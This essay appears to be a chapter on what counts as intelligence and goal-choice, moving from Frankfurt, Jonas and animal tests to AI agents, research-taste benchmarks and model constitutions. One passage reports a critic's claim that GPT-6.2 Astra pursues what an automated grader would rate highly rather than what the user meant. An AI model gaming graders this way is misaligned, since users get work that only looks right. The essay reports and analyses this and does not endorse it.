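People can ask whether they should give in to their needs, which rats probably can't do. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt treated this ability as what distinguishes persons from other creatures. People want things, but they also want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on a *wanton*. He thought all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too.

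Frankfurt compared two addicts. One hates his addiction and tries to resist it, but fails. The other takes the drug because he craves it, and has no view about whether he should act on the craving. If it conflicts with a desire to stay at home, he acts on whichever is stronger and doesn't mind which that is.

Frankfurt pointed out that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, so the second addict might still be a brilliant planner. Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person whose will can be free, not what makes someone intelligent. If both addicts need money by the evening and find equally clever ways to get it, the one who hates himself for it isn't cleverer. So being a wanton is no reason to deny that an animal is intelligent, unless one already accepts that intelligence lies in choosing goals.

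An agent that can assess its needs has more to exercise judgment about. In July 1909 the suffragette Marion Wallace Dunlop, a prisoner in London, stopped eating because the authorities wouldn't treat her as a political prisoner. They released her after 91 hours. She still felt the need to eat, but she had decided that something else mattered more. She also used the need as a means, since a hunger strike puts pressure on a government only because everyone knows people have to eat.

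Going without food isn't enough to show this kind of judgment. Male emperor penguins fast for about four months of the Antarctic winter, and for much of that time they balance an egg on their feet. In 1911 three members of Captain Scott's expedition found penguins that had lost their eggs, or never had one, sitting on lumps of ice. A penguin that keeps fasting while it sits on ice is probably not weighing its hunger against anything. Wallace Dunlop's fast depended on its purpose. If the authorities had met her demand on the second day, she would have had no reason to continue, and an observer could have seen whether she ate.

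Wang has another account of how people differ from animals, which doesn't require people to assess anything. He thinks that goals often begin as ways to meet a bodily need and then continue without it, as when someone who learned to cook in order to eat comes to cook for pleasure. He argues that people's most distinctive goals are the ones furthest removed from their biological origins. If so, a person can end up with very unusual goals without ever judging a need, and a passion for opera, for example, shouldn't be taken as a sign that someone chose it.

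### Needs as the source of an agent's own goals

For Kant and Frankfurt, a need happens to an agent, and the agent's own contribution begins when it takes a position on that need. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued nearly the opposite, that a living thing has goals of its own because it has needs.

Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the matter it is made of, an organism has to keep replacing its matter by eating, drinking and breathing, or it ceases to exist. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", since an organism isn't tied to any particular matter but always has to find more. Its existence depends on what it does, so things can go well or badly for it.

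Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat serves its owner's purpose, while a rat has a purpose of its own. Keramati and Gutkin's first formula could describe either just as easily, because a thermostat also has a set point. But if the room freezes, nothing need happen to the thermostat, and the people who wanted the room warm are the ones who suffer.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, developed the idea in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). He pointed out that keeping itself going only makes a system alive rather than dead, and doesn't explain how anything could be better or worse for it while it is alive. He therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity, which is an organism's ability to detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to act in time. For example, a bacterium might swim towards sugar when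 its surroundings get poorer.

Jonas's argument seriously challenges a common reason for dismissing animals, that a goal an animal didn't choose isn't really its own. A rat didn't choose to need food, but the need is the rat's and not a breeder's or experimenter's. The argument also helps with Smith's demand that a thinker must care, because a hungry animal has something to lose if it is wrong about where the food is.

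The account is less convincing as a complete theory of where goals come from. Salmon swim upriver to spawn and die there, and an addict's craving may kill him, yet these goals are as much their own as hunger is. Wallace Dunlop's goal was also her own, and she risked her life for it, though Jonas thought all an organism's goals grew out of its need to stay alive. His followers can say that a living thing acquires further goals once it has some, but then need explains only how it first comes to have goals.

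Having a goal of its own does not make an agent intelligent. On this view, Di Paolo's bacterium has one, and so does a dandelion. The crow differs from the bacterium in how much it takes into account when meeting its need, and an assessor can investigate that without deciding whose goal the crow is pursuing.

### Testing an agent that has a need

Acting from need should count neither for nor against an agent's intelligence. The rats with little practice deserve some credit for choosing a means, and the crows deserve much more. The salt-starved rats at the lever earned none for that performance, though they might do well in another test. An assessor can judge a new agent in the same way by adapting Adams and Dickinson's method. For example, a cat might yowl at a kitchen cupboard at six every evening until its owner opens a tin of food.

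1. **Identify the need and check that it is present.** The cat may want company rather than dinner. The owner can offer it food and see whether it eats.
2. **Change the usual route.** The owner moves the tins to a cupboard in the hall while the cat is watching, and sees where it goes at six.
3. **Change what the outcome is worth.** On another day the owner lets the cat eat as much of the same food as it likes at half past five. It should have been full of this food before, because rats needed that experience.
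4. **Change something that shouldn't matter.** The owner moves the cups. A cat that stops yowling after this was probably reacting to the disturbance, and may have been doing so in the other tests too.
5. **Look at what it does first.** If the cat spends a week at the old cupboard and then tries the hall, it has learned from failure. If it goes to the hall on the first evening, it has used what it saw.

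The results may be mixed. A cat that goes straight to the hall but yowls there even when it is full is choosing its route but following a habit about when to ask. The owner should also watch for answers that the test didn't allow for, as with the bees on the ceiling. For example, a cat that ignores both cupboards and goes next door, where the neighbour also keeps tins, has not failed the test.

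## Assessing machines that are given their goals

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task over many steps by itself, to find a restaurant for six clients on Thursday. The agent didn't choose this goal, just as a cat doesn't choose to be hungry. If acting from a need counts neither for nor against an animal's intelligence, acting on a request shouldn't count for or against a machine's.

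Needs and requests still differ in ways that matter to an assessor. A cat feels full when it has eaten enough, but an agent gets no such signal from a request when it has done what the user wanted. It can book a steakhouse, report success and never learn that two of the clients are vegetarian. The agent can ask the user what they want, though, whereas the cat has no one to ask. If the dinner goes badly, the user loses the clients and the agent loses nothing, so by Jonas's standard the goal is the user's, but that doesn't affect how well the agent chose the restaurant.

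The agent also has dispositions that the user didn't supply. Developers train it by rewarding some outputs over others, which might, for example, make it tend to check before spending money. These dispositions resemble the cat's appetite, because they were there before the request and the agent didn't choose them. They can also conflict with the request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an automated grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. When such an agent does a task badly, it may have lacked the ability, or it may have been skilfully pursuing something other than what the user wanted.

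### Who gets the credit

Abraham says that when a computer solves a problem, the intelligence belongs to its programmer, who exercised the judgment. This claim is most convincing for simple calculations, such as multiplying 36,786,489 by 46,891,388, an example given by a reader of his website. A person could do this by hand, slowly and with a good chance of a mistake. The programmer knows what the computer will do at every stage, so the machine saves labour but adds no method of its own.

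The reader contrasted this with a neural network, a program that gets most of its abilities from training rather than written instructions. Someone can give a network the rules of chess and let it play itself millions of times until it is better than any human. The programmer needs to know only the rules and can't explain how the program plays, so the reader asked how the intelligence could be the programmer's. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing itself. In 2017 it played 100 games against one of the strongest existing chess programs, winning 28 and losing none.

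In *Neural Networks and Intelligence*, Abraham replied that the intelligence belongs to the programmer and the people who developed the theory of neural networks. A reader called Eli then imagined buying a ready-made network that can't do anything yet. He teaches it the rules of a game and presses a button, and soon it can beat anyone in the world. Eli argued that this knowledge came out of nothing unless the computer has some intelligence. Abraham answered that it could come out of nothing, as long as somebody wise had worked out that networks can be trained.

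Eli's premise is doubtful, since evolution produced birds that navigate superbly without anyone teaching them. But the reply undermines Abraham's own claim about who gets the credit. The developers deserve credit for freely deciding how to train the network, but they didn't decide where to put the knight on move 20. Abraham's definition requires a free decision to compare with the correct move, so the intelligence in that move belongs to nobody.

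When a chess teacher's pupil becomes world champion, the teacher gets credit for the teaching and the pupil gets credit for the games. Abraham could reply that the pupil is free and the network isn't, but then his reason for denying the network credit is its lack of freedom, not the fact that somebody built it.

An assessor can divide the credit more usefully by finding out what each party supplied. The maker of a calculator supplied the method of multiplying, even though she couldn't have predicted its answers. AlphaZero's makers supplied a method of learning, and training produced its way of playing. Users can also supply part of a solution, as when someone gives a program the MIU puzzle and does the hard part for it by adding "try counting the I's".

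### Lovelace and Turing

The idea that a machine's achievements belong to its maker is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that machines often surprised him, which is weak evidence of originality, since a roulette wheel can surprise people too. He admitted that he was often surprised because he had done his own calculations carelessly. But he thought that people who dismiss such surprises wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing how to beat a grandmaster. So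 people can order a machine to do something without knowing what it will come up with.

Turing also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work hadn't grown from what their teachers taught them, or from following well-known general principles. To be consistent, anyone who says that training prevents a machine from having ideas of its own should say the same about a physicist's education.

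Later in the paper he proposed building machines that learn, and remarked that their teachers would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them. That description fits Eli's network, which came nearly seventy years later. Lovelace's statement can still be true of such a machine, because people know how to order it to learn, but it no longer limits what the machine can find out.

### What computers were not supposed to do

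Another reader asked Abraham whether his definition had any practical consequences, such as things a computer will never be able to do. In *A Practical Difference in the Definition of Intelligence*, Abraham answered that this depends on whether human thought works like a Turing machine, Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. He was inclined to think it doesn't, in which case people can probably do some things that a computer can't unless a person programs it to.

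He gave no example there, but his discussion of the MIU puzzle suggests one, that people can invent methods of solution and computers can't. This turned out to be false in 2026.

A problem called 3-SAT makes a good test. In one illustration, a host's guests have set conditions, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cara comes", and the host must find out whether any guest list satisfies every condition. Ten possible guests give 1,024 lists, and fifty give more than a quadrillion. Over several decades researchers found methods much faster than checking every list, but even with the best method each extra guest multiplied the work by about 1.3. Most experts believed some multiplication of this kind was unavoidable, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

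In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm with no human input. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of guests. If it grew as the square root of that number, for example, 10,000 guests would give an exponent of 100 instead of 10,000, though the title doesn't specify that rate.

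People had posed the problem, but nobody had supplied the method, because most of those who might have done so thought there wasn't one. Abraham could point to his proviso, since people did program Claude. But if "programs it" includes building a system that then finds methods by itself, no computer could ever have proved him wrong. His prediction can be tested only if the proviso means that a person supplies the method.

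Abraham can keep his definition, because it never implied the prediction. A process that no Turing machine could carry out might still be determined by prior causes, so showing that thought isn't computation wouldn't show that it is free. The definition also allows an unfree machine to reach every result that a free person can. Abraham can therefore say that Claude found the algorithm without exercising judgment.

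No performance, however impressive, can therefore count against Abraham's definition. That isn't absurd in itself, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if it was printed in the wrong place. But the police can sometimes trace a note to the press that printed it, while nobody can trace a decision to a choice that had no cause. An assessor who adopts the definition has to decide about the machine before looking at anything it does.

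Without the requirement of freedom, an assessor can investigate whether a machine meets the judgment definition. Claude may have chosen promising approaches and dropped bad ones for good reasons, or it may have tried a vast number until one worked. The finished algorithm is the same either way, so the assessor needs evidence about how a machine chooses what to try.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers call this kind of judgment "research taste". *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what to pursue, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of tactical taste.

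The test consisted of eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the data to train a language model on. The model being assessed described experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote all the code, so that being better at programming gave no advantage. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, used the same programming assistant under the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

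The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. OpenAI's older o1 had a multiplier of 0.07.

This is strong evidence of skill in choosing means. It is also some evidence of judgment, because no rule settles which experiment to run next. But Opus 5.5 may owe part of its lead to having absorbed far more published research than the experts, who got between 4 and 16 paid hours to read up on their field. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty, and it classified none as containing a newly invented component. Many of the better ones combined published techniques. The experts had the same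 limitation, since 72 per cent of their submissions were also combinations and none was an invention. 3-SAT provides better evidence on whether machines can invent methods.

The transcripts contain evidence about judgment that the scores don't. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their score varied when they repeated an experiment unchanged, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was worse than these experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one, which is a weakness in judgment even in a run that ends well.

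Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of the problems vaguer by telling the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, these falls could be due to chance, and no human attempted the vaguer versions. Both models built their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real scores badly. Opus 5.0 was doing something like specifying an end, because it had to work out what would count as success before it could pursue it.

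Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem, and they say they didn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving. Their results therefore bear on intelligence defined as choosing means, and partly on intelligence defined as exercising judgment, but not on intelligence defined as choosing goals.

### Deciding what is worth investigating

It is harder to test whether a machine can tell a good research project from a poor one, because nobody can quickly check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers instead. A model wrote proposals for research on AI safety, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and were given with strong confidence. It estimates that another researcher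 would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time.

Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

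Experts can also be wrong, and a model that spotted a promising proposal the whole field underrated would lose marks. The models had to compare proposals that other people had requested, in a field that other people had chosen. The test therefore measures judgment, as far as the researchers' own judgment is good, and it measures the choice of goals only in the sense of choosing a project within a larger aim.

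The two results together don't show that machines generally choose experiments well and projects badly. Some models, including Opus 5.0, took both tests, but the tests covered different kinds of research, and only one had an objective score. The forum discussion of *TASTE* includes a warning that nobody knows how far taste in research that is easy to check carries over to research that isn't.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated means from goals within a single task. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a design that could answer it. Without knowing which was which, graders compared these proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. The graders judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach people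 more.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost all the models released in 2026 beat him more often than not. Most of them still did worse on the questions. This isn't clear evidence that the models choose means better than goals, because the human graders didn't agree with one another about which questions were good. If experts can't consistently tell good questions from bad ones, a low mark doesn't show that the model chose badly. Hall and Myers also wonder whether people value a research question partly because a human asked it, but that can't easily explain the low marks, since the graders didn't know who had asked what.

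In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models without using graders. They gave the models the research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely the models' proposals matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short. But researchers follow fashions and apply for the grants that are available, so the test rewards a model for predicting what researchers will do, whether or not it is the best thing to do.

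In all these tests, somebody told the model to come up with or assess a project. Schmidtz's Kate started from a similar position, with a general goal of finding a more specific one. But she went on to care about surgery once she found it, and no test of proposals can show whether a model would do the same.

### Where the agent ends and what it is after

An assessor has to know what a machine is before asking whether it chose its goal. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference. They examine four properties that philosophers and biologists consider essential to an agent: having a boundary, being the source of its own actions, having goals, and adapting. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a prior choice by the observer. An observer could attribute a goal to almost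 anything, even a rock, which could have the goal of staying where it is, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals count.

The hardest part of assessing an AI agent is often deciding what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is only the trained model, a request for a restaurant comes from outside it. If the agent also includes a file of standing instructions, in which the user once wrote "book a client dinner every month", the goal comes from inside the agent, even though the model is the same.

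Results can also depend on where the boundary between an agent and its tools is drawn. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning. A reported score should therefore specify which setup was tested, whether that software is considered part of the agent or a tool it uses.

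Questions about agency still have right answers once the frame is chosen, just as a passenger has a definite speed once you choose to measure it from the train or from the platform. Abel and colleagues tell the assessor to state the frame, but they don't measure intelligence on any of the three definitions. Their argument is most troublesome for the goal definition, which depends on whether the assessor can tell if a goal came from the agent.

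The ARC games mainly measure skill in choosing means. The model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize reports that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. This may have helped it in the same way that the letters help people with the MIU puzzle. The model also had to work out what the goal was, which takes more than following an instruction, but the designer had already chosen that goal and hidden it.

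*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. Everitt and colleagues set tasks with blocks and broke them into smaller parts. A model that can accurately estimate a block's height as a separate task should be able to do so just as accurately when building a tower. They used each model's results on the parts to work out how well it could do on the whole task, then compared this with how well it did.

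Suppose random choices would score 20 on a task and a model's abilities should allow it to score 80. If it scores 50, it has covered half the distance between the two. Most of the models fell short of what their abilities should have allowed, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

None of the three definitions of intelligence equates it with goal-directedness. A bright student who is bored by an exam has ability but doesn't apply it. Measuring goal-directedness is useful alongside the definition of intelligence as choosing means, because it helps explain low scores. A model that can't estimate heights may build the same poor tower as one that can but doesn't use that ability, and only the first result is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

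### When the instructions run out

The companies that make these agents also have to decide how much to leave to judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model and is also used in training. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they don't fit. Its second reason is that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broader lesson. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the person, it might also learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few cases where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters more.

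OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions do not cover. Under the revised version, a user's instructions are still ordinarily the clearest sign of what the user values. Both companies have run into the problem Kant described, that no list of rules can determine how those rules should be applied.

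These documents record what the makers want, and an assessor needs other evidence to find out whether they got it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model fills routine gaps in a request from the context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. Mowshowitz found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. The first source is a company describing its own product and the second is one critic's opinion of a later version, so neither is strong evidence. But Mowshowitz's description is consistent, because a machine could be superb at reaching a definite goal and still be poor at working out what the goal is when the request leaves it unclear.

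The request for a client dinner can test for this. Suppose the best-rated restaurant is up two flights of stairs, and a note from last year in the user's calendar, which the agent can read, mentions that one client uses a wheelchair. A good agent will choose somewhere else or ask. If that client then drops out, the agent should reconsider because the stairs no longer matter, but it shouldn't reconsider if she only changes her surname.

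The assessor should then look at the standing instructions. If the user wrote "always check for step-free access" there months ago, the user had already thought of the stairs, and the agent deserves credit only for finding and applying that instruction.
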